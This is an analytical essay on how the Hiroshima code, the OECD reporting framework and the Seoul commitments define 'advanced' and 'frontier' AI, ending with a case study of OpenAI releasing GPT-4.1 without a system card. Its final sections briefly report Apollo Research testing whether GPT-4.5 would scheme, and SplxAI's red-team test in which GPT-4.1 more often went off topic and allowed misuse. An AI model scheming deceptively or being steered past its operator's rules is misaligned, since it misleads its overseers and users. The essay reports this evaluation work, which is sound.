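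The Canadian telecoms company TELUS took "advanced" to include much more modest products. In response to a question about public documentation of advanced AI systems, TELUS's *Transparency Report* (2025) describes a customer-support tool that the company launched in May 2024. An outside assessor had checked the tool against an international privacy standard, and TELUS had written frequently asked questions about what the tool could and could not do. The answer does not name the underlying model. Its developer would be the one to test it for dangerous capabilities, and TELUS reported on the part of the system it controlled.

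TELUS Digital, a related company that sells IT services, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about itself. According to Bogen and colleagues, it marked several sections of its report "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Yet TELUS Digital's *Transparency Report* (2025) describes an inventory of every tool in the company that involves AI, and the company assesses each tool against the risk categories of the EU AI Act. At 43 pages, the report was the second longest in Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions, after Microsoft's.

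The shortest submission came from Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees. Its nine pages describe how it advises clients, since its business is helping others develop AI.

The code sets no threshold for "advanced AI systems", so three of these companies used existing standards. OpenAI used its own capability levels, Anthropic referred to its own safety documentation, and TELUS Digital used EU legal categories. Each choice is defensible, but readers cannot use the reports to judge whether one company is more careful than another, because the reports do not cover the same kind of thing.

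The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), covers 20 of the submissions. In announcing it, the OECD emphasised that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. According to MLex's summary, *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), the OECD also found that larger developers tend to have better methods for assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrate on specific risks and pass information to customers through contracts, where the public does not see it. Hersey's MLex article *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025) attributed the wide variation between reports partly to the unstructured questionnaire.

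### Version 2.0

The OECD responded by widening the framework further in version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026 (OECD, 2026). The new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions that fit its role. TELUS would no longer have to answer as though it had trained a model. An accompanying OECD press release (2026) says the revision extends the framework "beyond large model developers". Neither announcement changes the underlying code or offers a test for which systems count as advanced.

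| Text | Whom it addresses | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding Principles, October 2023 | Organisations developing and using them, and "all AI actors" | "The most advanced", then "advanced" |
| Code of conduct, October 2023 | Organisations developing them | "The most advanced", then "advanced" |
| Reporting framework, February 2025 | Organisations developing them | "Advanced" |
| Reporting framework 2.0, May 2026 | Developers, deployers and providers | "Advanced" |

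Separating the roles removes much of the confusion about who should answer what, which had put off some potential participants. Bogen and colleagues heard from specialised companies that had thought the framework was a forum for foundation model developers. But a model developer with ten models still has to decide which ones to discuss.

### Wide reach and weak obligations

One argument for leaving "advanced AI systems" without a threshold is that more organisations can report. On 30 November 2026 the OECD's index listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. The reporting organisations included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but also RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a preparatory school in South Korea. A clause limited to models beyond the frontier would have given most of these organisations nothing to report. Their reports can help a hospital choosing between suppliers,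 for example, which may care more about how a software company handles incidents than about who leads a benchmark.

The G7 has also not needed to amend the term "advanced AI systems", which applies to the models of 2026 as easily as to those of 2023. By contrast, the United States had to update its export limit on computers repeatedly.

These are good reasons to use a loose term in a questionnaire about how organisations manage AI, but weaker reasons to use it in a promise about particular releases. A report from a school adds to the total but doesn't show whether the developer of a powerful new model has tested it. The developers that matter most for that purpose also have the most freedom over whether to report and how much to say. Bogen and colleagues observed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail, although they had the resources to say more, and referred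 readers to documents they had selected. Meta was not among the 24 submitters. Mistral AI, a French model developer, pledged in May 2026 to submit a report, but the index had none from it by the end of November.

Suppose the developer Larch endorses the code, reports on its flagship model, and then releases a cheaper one without a safety report. To show that this is a breach, a critic would have to establish that the cheaper model is advanced, that its release was significant, and that a report would have been proportionate to the risk. Larch can dispute all three. Under the July White House clause, the critic could at least compare the model's test scores with GPT-4's, but the code names no model for comparison.

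The OECD's checks will not settle which systems count as "advanced". According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not verify the substance of the answers, and a listing does not certify that the organisation complies with the code. The OECD can remove an organisation from the list for missing the yearly deadline, ignoring a request for more information or giving inaccurate answers, but the grounds for removal do not include leaving out a system.

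The OECD can also delist an organisation that acts inconsistently with its own submission, which gives critics a more usable ground for complaint. Anthropic wrote that it publishes a card or addendum with each model release. If it released a model without one, the breach would be clear without anyone having to decide whether the model was advanced. A company can therefore commit itself to more than the code requires by making a specific statement in its submission, although the only penalty for breaking that commitment would be removal from a web page.

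If the original questionnaire had included a fortieth question asking which systems the organisation counts as advanced, every submitter would have stated this in its report. Governments would not have needed to agree on a threshold. Companies might still have resisted the question. Bogen and colleagues describe interviews by researchers at the University of Tokyo in which participants objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports, and a list of covered systems would make such comparisons much easier.

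## The Seoul commitments: models that match or exceed the most advanced

Sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included all seven companies that had signed the July White House text, along with Mistral AI in France, Naver in South Korea and Zhipu.ai in China. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025.

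Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, its policy for severe risks, by the next summit in France. The framework must set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain what the company will do if a model reaches them. In the strongest promise, signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. These promises apply only to frontier AI, as defined in a footnote.

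### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

AGORA's copy of the commitments defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Every reference to models or systems in the commitments applies only to frontier AI.

This limit applies to more of the commitments than the White House one did. The July commitment on societal research concerned the risks of AI systems in general, but its Seoul counterpart concerns only the risks of frontier models and systems. The Seoul limit may not apply to the signatories' promise to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, because that promise refers to content rather than models. A signatory might therefore have to label pictures from an image generator that is not general-purpose, though it could reply that the whole list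 concerns practices "related to frontier AI safety".

Most of the footnote's wording comes from the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, defined frontier AI. The 28 countries that attended and the European Union then agreed on a slightly different description, which the UK government published in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

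| | UK summit introduction, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul footnote, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of AI | Models | Models, and some narrow AI | Models or systems |
| Range of tasks | "can perform a wide variety" | "could perform a wide variety" | "can perform a wide variety" |
| Compared with | "today's most advanced models" | "today's most advanced models" | "the most advanced models" |
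| Narrow but dangerous AI | Outside the definition, but on the agenda | Included | Not mentioned |

The Seoul drafters dropped "today's". In 2023, the word most naturally referred to the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, gives as examples. A standard fixed at that date was adequate for the agenda of a two-day meeting, but the Seoul commitments have no end date, and a comparison with 2023 models would soon have covered almost every new language model. Without "today's", no word in the footnote refers to a particular date, which supports the moving reading more clearly than the White House's "current" does.

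The Seoul commitments also dropped narrow AI, meaning AI designed for one task or a few. The UK government had put some of it on the Bletchley agenda because nobody could know how general the riskiest future systems would be, and because a general system might use narrow ones as tools. The Bletchley Declaration went further and described the frontier as including narrow AI "that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Read literally, it also requires the narrow AI to match the most advanced models. A program that designs toxic molecules cannot match GPT-4 at most things, so its drafters presumably meant to compare only the dangerous capability.

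The word "general-purpose" in the Seoul footnote excludes the drug-discovery system that proposed thousands of poisons. It also excludes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which the British discussion paper had already set aside as narrow. The governments at Bletchley were describing where risks lay, so a loose phrase such as "relevant specific narrow AI" did no harm. The Seoul companies were promising to withhold products, and under the same phrase each would have had to guess which of its tools were relevant. But a signatory that builds a powerful tool for designing viruses has promised nothing about it at Seoul, unless it connects the tool to a general model and the combination qualifies as a frontier system.

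The Seoul drafters added "or systems" to the definition of frontier AI, but the footnote still compares those systems with "the most advanced models". A developer could take a less capable model and give it a browser, a code editor and a program that splits long tasks into steps. If the resulting system matched the best model working without tools, it would be frontier AI on a literal reading, even though the model inside it would not be. The UK government noted in its discussion paper that such additions can give a model entirely new capabilities without changing the model itself.

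### What "match or exceed" changes

The Seoul footnote, unlike the July White House clause, covers the current leader and any model that equals it. On the day of the Seoul announcement, GPT-4o was eight days old and had the highest score on Epoch AI's capability index, so OpenAI's Seoul promises covered it from the start.

Exact ties are rare, however, so "match" makes little difference to new releases unless scores within some margin also count. The next table uses the Epoch scores given earlier for five releases by Seoul signatories. The fixed-date column compares each release with GPT-4o's 128.8, the best score when the companies signed.

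| Release | Score | Best score before it | Fixed-date reading | Moving reading, no margin | Moving reading, one-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI, July 2024) | 126.9 | 130.0 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 129.0 | 130.0 | Covered | Outside | Covered |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, update (Google, September 2024) | 132.7 | 136.6 | Covered | Outside | Outside |
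| Phi-4 (Microsoft, December 2024) | 131.0 | 136.6 | Covered | Outside | Outside |
| o1 (OpenAI, December 2024) | 142.7 | 136.6 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

With no margin, the moving reading covers only o1, as the White House clause does. A margin of one point adds Llama 3.1 405B, probably the most important of the other four for a safety promise, since anyone could download it. The case for a margin is strong because a gap of one point is no evidence that one model is weaker than another, as the overlapping confidence intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus showed. "Match" could reasonably mean "not measurably worse", which would give a company that is unsure about its model a reason to test it. But the footnote contains no margin, so a company can read "match" strictly if it prefers.

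A covered model may also leave the category. GPT-4o held the record for about five weeks, until Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. Under the moving reading with no margin, GPT-4o then stopped being frontier AI. This did not affect OpenAI's pre-release duties, which fell due before GPT-4o launched. But signatories also promised to monitor how close a model is to an intolerable level of risk. If researchers had found in August that GPT-4o could help with a weapon, OpenAI could have argued that the monitoring promise no longer applied, although the model had not changed and people were still using it. It would be sensible for a model to stay covered once it has qualified, but the footnote has no rule on this.

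### One leader and three followers

Suppose four companies release models in the same week. Rowan's model is widely regarded as the best. The followers come from Larch, Hazel and Elm. Each company runs the same three tests, with these scores out of 100:

| Developer | Coding | Biology | Hacking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Larch | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Hazel | 78 | 68 | 61 | 69 |
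| Elm | 62 | 74 | 44 | 60 |

The footnote refers to "the capabilities present in the most advanced models" but gives no rule for combining them. At least five rules fit the wording more or less well, and they give very different results.

| What a model must do to "match" | Rowan | Larch | Hazel | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal or beat Rowan's average | Covered | Covered | Outside | Outside |
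| Come within two points of Rowan's average | Covered | Covered | Covered | Outside |
| Equal or beat Rowan on every test | Covered | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Equal or beat Rowan on at least one test | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Equal the best score on every test | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The last rule is arguably the most literal, because the footnote refers to models in the plural and to all their capabilities. No company leads on everything, so the rule would cover nobody, which the governments cannot have intended. An average across capabilities is the obvious alternative, but the Seoul drafters did not use the word "overall", as the White House did when it wanted a judgement across many abilities.

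Hazel's exclusion under the strict average also depends on a gap of only one point. If each test has 200 questions, luck in the choice of questions would typically move an average of 70 by about two points in either direction, so a second set of questions might well put Hazel ahead. Larch and Hazel could also each pick the three tests for the comparison, because the footnote doesn't name any.

Any average can hide a model's strength in one area. Elm's model is ten points behind overall but the best of the four at biology. If the concern is biological weapons, it is the first model to test, but only the one-test rule covers it.

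Three months later Rowan releases a successor that scores 86, 76 and 66, for an average of 76. All four original models now fall outside every rule except the one-test rule, which still covers Larch because of its coding score. A company that released a copy of Rowan's original model that day would have no obligations under the strict average, although the same model required a full risk assessment in the spring.

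### Who compares the models, and when

In its 2023 summit introduction, the UK government wrote that it was working to identify where the frontier of AI development was and where it might move. An official list of frontier models, updated every month or so, would have spared companies from having to compare their own models with the most advanced ones. The Seoul footnote refers to no list and no body, so each signatory decides for itself whether a model qualifies. The drafters added that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a risk threshold, but they set no such requirement for the definition that determines whether a company has to set thresholds for a model at all.

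The comparison may include models that outsiders cannot see. The White House compared new models with "released" ones, but the Seoul footnote omits that word. If Rowan keeps a stronger model in-house, Larch cannot know whether its own release matches the most advanced model. Rowan could also use the hidden model to exempt a weaker version that it sells, as it could under the September White House text.

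The Seoul text requires a risk assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Before training, a company can only forecast whether its model will be frontier AI. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) describes one way to do this. Meta lists the model's expected capabilities, the types of data it will handle, its intended uses and the compute required, and picks a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies' models as well as its own. It then compares the new model with that class throughout development.

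The footnote applies to each model based on its own capabilities, so a small version of a leading model is not covered if it is less capable than the leader, even if the developer trained it on the leader's answers. A company can therefore say that a release is not a frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 in 2025. A fine-tuned model (one trained further for some purpose) is covered if it still matches the best models. The footnote does not specify whether an earlier assessment of the original model is enough for the fine-tuned one.

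The definition is harder to apply to products. A bank's chatbot that answers only questions about mortgages may run on the best model in the world. The model is frontier AI, but the chatbot is not, because it cannot do a wide variety of tasks. The model's developer is therefore responsible for the assessment. If a signatory builds a general assistant on another company's model, however, the assistant may also count as a frontier system. Both companies would then have promised to assess overlapping technology, and each might assume that the other had done the tests.

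### How signatories restated the scope

Signatories could settle these questions in their own safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All twelve had signed the Seoul text, counting Google DeepMind as part of Google.

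Meta at first stayed closest to the footnote's wording. Its 2025 framework cited the Seoul commitments and repeated "match or exceed", but applied the phrase to Meta's "forthcoming most advanced models and systems". The added word "forthcoming" excluded Llama 3.1 405B and everything else Meta had already released. "Most advanced" could also be read as an extra condition, requiring a model to be among Meta's own best as well as at least equal to the industry's.

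Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework also cites Seoul, but it covers "frontier models developed by Amazon", and its main text sets no test for which models count as frontier. This matters because Amazon's models have not always been close to the leaders. Nova Pro, for example, was almost 13 points behind o1-mini on Epoch's index, although o1-mini had come out three months earlier. Nova Pro was therefore not frontier AI under the Seoul definition. Amazon still evaluated a later model, Nova Premier, under the framework, so it evidently uses "frontier" to include the best of its own models. The framework also requires a new evaluation before any major update that could meaningfully raise a deployed model's capabilities.

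Microsoft has departed furthest from the footnote's definition. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) traces its origin to the Seoul commitments, but it now covers any model that is "in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", and names the EU AI Act and the laws of California and New York. The change log lists this alignment with regulation among the February 2026 revisions. A model can therefore fall under the framework because of the compute used to train it, even if a rival's model is more capable. However, the EU's test of "high-impact capabilities" still compares a model with the most advanced ones.

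Microsoft also covers a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning took more than a third of the compute used for the base model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so fine-tuning it would have to take more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to meet this threshold, roughly 60% of Epoch's estimate for the whole of GPT-4's training. If another developer has not disclosed its base model's compute, Microsoft sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24, so the threshold for Llama would have been about a quarter as high if Meta had not disclosed its figure.

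Once a model is in scope, Microsoft tests it for six general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and advanced software engineering, on benchmarks where the best models typically score below 70%. It runs these tests during and after pre-training, after post-training, before deployment, and at least every six months from then on. A model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment for dangerous ones. So Microsoft specifies both when to compare models and which tests to use. To keep to the 70% ceiling, it also has to replace benchmarks as models master them.

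Meta replaced its framework on 8 April 2026, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and published a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark, the same day. The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* promises a "preparedness report" with each open or closed release of "Frontier AI". An existing model needs a new report if an update uses substantially more compute or crosses a risk threshold, or if new tools or types of input materially raise its capabilities in the areas the framework covers. Meta also promises to update a report promptly if something changes the risk assessment, such as a major incident. This addresses the problem of GPT-4o in August, because the duty depends on what happens with the model, not on its rank.

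| Framework | Coverage rule | Capability test | Compute | Company's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | "forthcoming most advanced models and systems" | Comparison with the most advanced models | Expected compute helps Meta choose comparable models | Meta chooses the comparable models |
| Amazon | "frontier models developed by Amazon" | Tests for dangerous capabilities, once a model is covered | No figure | Amazon decides which models are frontier |
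| Microsoft, 2026 | "in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws" | Six general abilities, once a model is covered | Thresholds in the laws; a third of the base model's compute for fine-tuning | Mainly in the choice of benchmarks and the deeper assessment |
| Meta, 2026 | "each closed or open Frontier AI release" | New report if changes materially raise relevant capabilities | New report after a substantial increase | Two named officers assign the level of risk |

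In these four frameworks, a model's rank largely no longer determines whether it is covered. Only Meta's first version explicitly based coverage on a comparison with the industry's best models, and Meta replaced it after fourteen months. Microsoft's rule is the easiest for an outsider to check because it relies on a statute, which a company has less freedom to interpret than its own policy.

Eight of the twenty signatories are missing from METR's December 2025 list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. Their absence does not prove that they published nothing, but it raises the question of whether a signatory that believes it builds no frontier model must publish a framework. The better reading is that it must, since the governments set the same deadline for everyone and a company can decide in advance how it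 would handle a frontier model. The companies undertook to develop their frontier models responsibly and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this" by publishing a framework, so a company with no such model can argue that it has nothing to demonstrate. But on that reading, a company could sign alongside OpenAI and Google without promising anything until it built a frontier model.

### Whether to stop at the leading models

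The argument for limiting severe-risk duties to the leading models rests on the new capabilities they may have. In its Bletchley discussion paper, the UK government reported that developers cannot reliably predict which new capabilities a larger model will have, and that users often find abilities that testing missed. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first in the strongest models. If a thorough assessment finds that the leading model cannot help with a biological weapon, a generally weaker model probably cannot either, and a second full assessment would be expensive and reveal little.

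Companies also say that a model behind the frontier gives little extra help to an attacker who can already use a better one. Amazon's thresholds count only the help a model gives beyond publicly available research and tools. Meta's 2025 framework covered only "net new" outcomes, which nobody could bring about with existing resources. Microsoft gives a practical reason. It builds many models for speed and efficiency, and wants to catch dangerous capabilities early without imposing the same requirements on less capable models.

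In a commentary on Bletchley, the Centre for Future Generations likewise defended the focus on frontier AI because of its unexpected behaviour, but warned policymakers not to neglect other systems. One of its examples of dangerous frontier AI was a self-driving car, which both the British definition and the Seoul footnote would have excluded because driving software is narrow.

Critics of a narrow scope can accept that the most advanced models become dangerous first and still object that less advanced models become dangerous later. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a weapon once it scores 140 on some index. A leading model at 150 and a follower at 145 both have that ability. The leader's developer may have added filters, account checks and monitoring that the follower could lack. An attacker whom the leader refuses can then turn to the follower, so the follower adds a lot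 of risk even though it is the weaker model. If its developer releases the weights, nobody can put those safeguards in place later.

Developers behind the frontier can also catch up at low cost. The UK government wrote that fine-tuning on good data can significantly improve a model in a particular field at "a tiny fraction of the cost of pre-training", and that many different actors could afford this if they had access to the model. The same paper cited research suggesting that, each year, better algorithms roughly halve the compute needed for a given level of performance. According to Fortune (2026), Meta claims much faster progress, saying it can now match the capabilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. At one halving a year, a tenfold saving would take more than three years. Meta's figure is self-reported and concerns one pair of models, but even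 the slower rate would allow many more developers to match last year's frontier.

The critics have the better argument once a leading model has proved dangerous. When tests suggest that the leading model is safe, they are also evidence that weaker models are safe, so there is little need to extend the duties to them. The need is greatest when tests suggest that the leading model is dangerous, because weaker models may be dangerous too. The Seoul footnote covers the same models in either case. A signatory could find that its second-best model poses a risk that its own framework calls intolerable, and its promise not to deploy such a model would still not apply, because the model does not match the most advanced ones.

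A threshold based on a fixed level of danger would avoid this problem. At the end of the Seoul summit, according to the UK government, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities pose severe risks without safeguards. Such a threshold would cover a model that trails the most advanced ones as soon as it became dangerous enough, provided that someone tested it. Microsoft intends to shift its first round of tests from general ability towards dangerous capabilities as the tests improve. But it plans to do so within its framework's existing scope, so models outside that scope would still miss those tests.

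## GPT-4.1: a release its developer said was not a frontier model

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, along with two smaller versions, mini and nano. It published test scores, prices and customers' comments, but no system card, the report on safety tests that usually came with its major models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card. OpenAI had signed the White House and Seoul commitments. If the spokesperson was right, the promises in those commitments about particular models did not apply to GPT-4.1.

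### From the API to ChatGPT

At first OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 only through its API, which software developers use to build models into their own products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* describes large gains in coding and in following instructions. The model can also take in a million tokens at once, about eight times as many as GPT-4o. The post calls the new models "a significant step forward in the practical application of AI" and has no section on safety.

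OpenAI gave a fuller explanation later that month. According to the news site CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson told the site about a 2023 post on OpenAI's website that refers to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", the wording of the July 2023 White House scope clause. The spokesperson also cited OpenAI's newly revised Preparedness Framework, which covers any deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks the company has not already addressed.

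In May OpenAI dropped its plan to offer GPT-4.1 only through the API, and on the 14th it added GPT-4.1 and the mini version to ChatGPT for paying users. Willison (2025) quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI cited popular demand and described GPT-4.1 as "a specialized model" for coding and following instructions. The same day, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended releasing the model without a card. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Am I crazy or is GPT-4.1 the best model for coding?*, he wrote that GPT-4.1 added no new modalities (types of input or output, such as sound) or ways of interacting with the model, and that it "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". He concluded that its safety considerations were substantial but different from those of frontier models.

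That month OpenAI also opened the safety evaluations hub, a web page of safety results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the hub covers how often models make things up, whether they produce harmful content, how well they follow instructions and how they respond to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). OpenAI's system cards also report tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

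### How capable GPT-4.1 was

In the launch post, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 only with its own models. It left out GPT-4, then two years old, and o3, which it released two days later. The table gives some of the published scores, in per cent.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
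| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.2 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 86.9 |
| Real software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Instructions over several turns (MultiChallenge) | 38.3 | 27.8 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 39.9 |
| Telling apart similar passages in a long text (MRCR) | 57.2 | 31.9 | 38.5 | 22.1 | 18.7 |

OpenAI gives scores for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o1 on 25 tests. GPT-4.1 beats GPT-4o on 24 of them but o1 on only eight, mostly in coding, long texts and images. It also trails GPT-4.5 on most of the tests given to both models. GPT-4.1 did best among OpenAI's models on software repairs, but The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had left out Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reportedly scored higher, at 70%.

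The best available comparison with GPT-4 is Epoch AI's capability index, on which GPT-4.1 scores roughly 137, about eleven points higher than GPT-4. That is about eight points above GPT-4o's score at the time of the Seoul summit, but more than five below the score of o1, which OpenAI released four months before GPT-4.1. Heidecke's comparison with o3 is also plausible, since even o3-mini, a smaller model, was well ahead of GPT-4.1 in mathematics and science.

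OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 was not among the leaders in general ability. The company did claim one record for the model, a score of 72.0% on questions about long videos without subtitles.

### The voluntary definitions applied to GPT-4.1

Whether OpenAI had committed to publishing a report on GPT-4.1 depends on how each text defines the models it covers. For two of the texts, it also depends on whether GPT-4.1 is compared with the models available on the day of signing or with those available when it was released.

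| Definition | Standard of comparison | GPT-4.1 | Duty if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023, fixed-date reading | GPT-4, at 126.2 | Covered | Red-teaming before release and a public report that includes safety evaluations |
| White House, July 2023, moving reading | The leaders of April 2025, including o1 at 142.7 | Outside | The same |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | None named | Open | A transparency report, if the release is significant |
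| Seoul footnote, May 2024, moving reading | The leaders of April 2025 | Outside, unless matching them on one test is enough | A risk assessment before deployment and public information on how the company applies its framework |
| Seoul footnote, May 2024, fixed-date reading | GPT-4o, at 128.8 | Covered | The same |

By citing the White House clause to CyberScoop, OpenAI in effect chose the moving reading. Under the fixed-date reading, the clause would have required a report, because GPT-4.1 is clearly more powerful than GPT-4. The moving reading is more natural, so OpenAI has a good case that it kept its White House promise. But no one outside the company had a say in the choice, and it became public only because a reporter asked.

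Under the fixed-date reading, OpenAI would probably also have owed a report on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. OpenAI says that this model matches or exceeds GPT-4o on tests of intelligence at 83% lower cost, and GPT-4o was already stronger than GPT-4. This is a reason to doubt that the companies understood the clause this way when they signed it.

The Seoul footnote is a little less favourable to OpenAI. On its loosest reading, a result on any single test is enough, so GPT-4.1's record score on a video test would qualify it. Its score for long texts, which was far ahead of o1's, might too. Even then, OpenAI could have met its Seoul promises without a system card, because signatories promised public transparency about how they apply their frameworks but not a separate report for each model.

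OpenAI would find it harder to argue that GPT-4.1 falls outside the Hiroshima code than outside the other two texts. It had described the models as a significant step forward, so it could hardly deny that the release was significant. If "advanced" means "most advanced", OpenAI could still reply that several models were better. Adding GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May might also count as the release of a new system, although the model was the same.

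### The sentence OpenAI deleted from the GPT-4.5 card

Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had used the same words about GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, which it released on 27 February 2025. In the first version of the system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". Its reasons were that the model had no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, and that it scored below o1, o3-mini and the company's deep research tool on most tests for dangerous capabilities.

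Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that OpenAI deleted the sentence hours later "for reasons unclear". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also notes in *GPT-4.5*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, that the sentence is missing from the updated card.

OpenAI still published the card, which includes its own tests for harmful answers, jailbreaks, false statements and bias. Two outside groups had also examined the model. METR had access to an earlier version for seven days and placed its ability to work independently between that of GPT-4o and o1. Apollo Research tested whether it would scheme, meaning act deceptively to reach a goal, and also placed it between GPT-4o and o1.

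The dangerous-capability tests of GPT-4.5 were worth publishing even though OpenAI did not regard it as a frontier model. OpenAI found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which it rated a medium risk. Given twelve attempts at each hacking exercise, the model solved 53% of those at high-school level but only 2% at professional level, so OpenAI rated its hacking risk low. These ratings mattered because, under the rules on the web page for OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, the company could deploy a model only if its risk was medium or below once safeguards were in place.

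| | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | GPT-4.1, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's position | "not a frontier model", then deleted | "not a frontier model", repeated in May |
| System card | Published at release | None |
| Published dangerous-capability tests at release | Four areas of risk | None |
| Outside safety tests published by OpenAI at release | METR and Apollo Research | None |

In February, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4.5 even though it said the model was not a frontier model. The card included evidence for that claim by showing that GPT-4.5 did worse than o1 on dangerous tasks. For GPT-4.1, readers had only general benchmarks, such as mathematics and coding, and had to assume that a model weaker than o1 at those was also less dangerous. That is a reasonable guess, but GPT-4.1 beat o1 at repairing software, and skill with code could plausibly carry over to hacking.

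GPT-4.5 was an experiment in scale, which may justify treating the two models differently, because a developer has more reason to look for surprises in its largest model. Lambert considers it a frontier model because the public had never been able to test a larger one. He estimates, without any figures from OpenAI, that its training took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by ten gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the usual threshold in United States law. A definition based on compute might therefore cover GPT-4.5 even though a comparison of capabilities excludes it.

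But OpenAI also intended GPT-4.1 to replace GPT-4.5, although only GPT-4.5 had a system card. In the April launch post, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July because GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost.

### An outside test by SplxAI

Soon after the release, researchers at SplxAI, a company that tests AI products by attacking them, compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o. CyberScoop reports that they set up a financial adviser chatbot and gave it the same eleven security instructions they had used in earlier tests of GPT-4o, covering matters such as leaking data and producing harmful content. They ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse.

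The team then added OpenAI's prompting advice for GPT-4.1 to the existing instructions. This did not solve the problem, and in some cases the error rate rose. Instructions written from scratch worked better, but they ran to almost 1,400 words and took four to five hours to get right. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, said the model performed well on specific tasks, but that it was very hard to spell out everything it must not do.

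SplxAI has a commercial interest in this result, because companies that worry about their chatbots are its potential customers. The design also favours GPT-4o, because the researchers first used the instructions with that model. "Three times as likely" could describe a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, which would be very different problems for a bank. The test measured how well a chatbot follows its operator's rules, not whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

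The result still has some use, because many businesses would do what SplxAI did and switch models without rewriting their instructions. OpenAI had published related tests for GPT-4.5. In one, the developer told the model to act as a mathematics tutor and not give away the answer, and a user tried to trick it into revealing it. GPT-4.5 resisted 77% of the time, against 33% for GPT-4o. If OpenAI had published a similar figure for GPT-4.1 at its release, customers could have compared it with SplxAI's claim.

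### Whether a follower needs a report

OpenAI's best argument is that a full set of tests on GPT-4.1 is unlikely to reveal a new danger if OpenAI has already examined o1 and o3. This is the usual argument for concentrating on the leading models, applied to OpenAI's own range. OpenAI published a system card for o3. The Preparedness Framework makes this argument a rule by requiring new work only when a deployment might reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. That is a better test than rank, because a model behind the leaders would still need examining if it might be dangerous in a new way.

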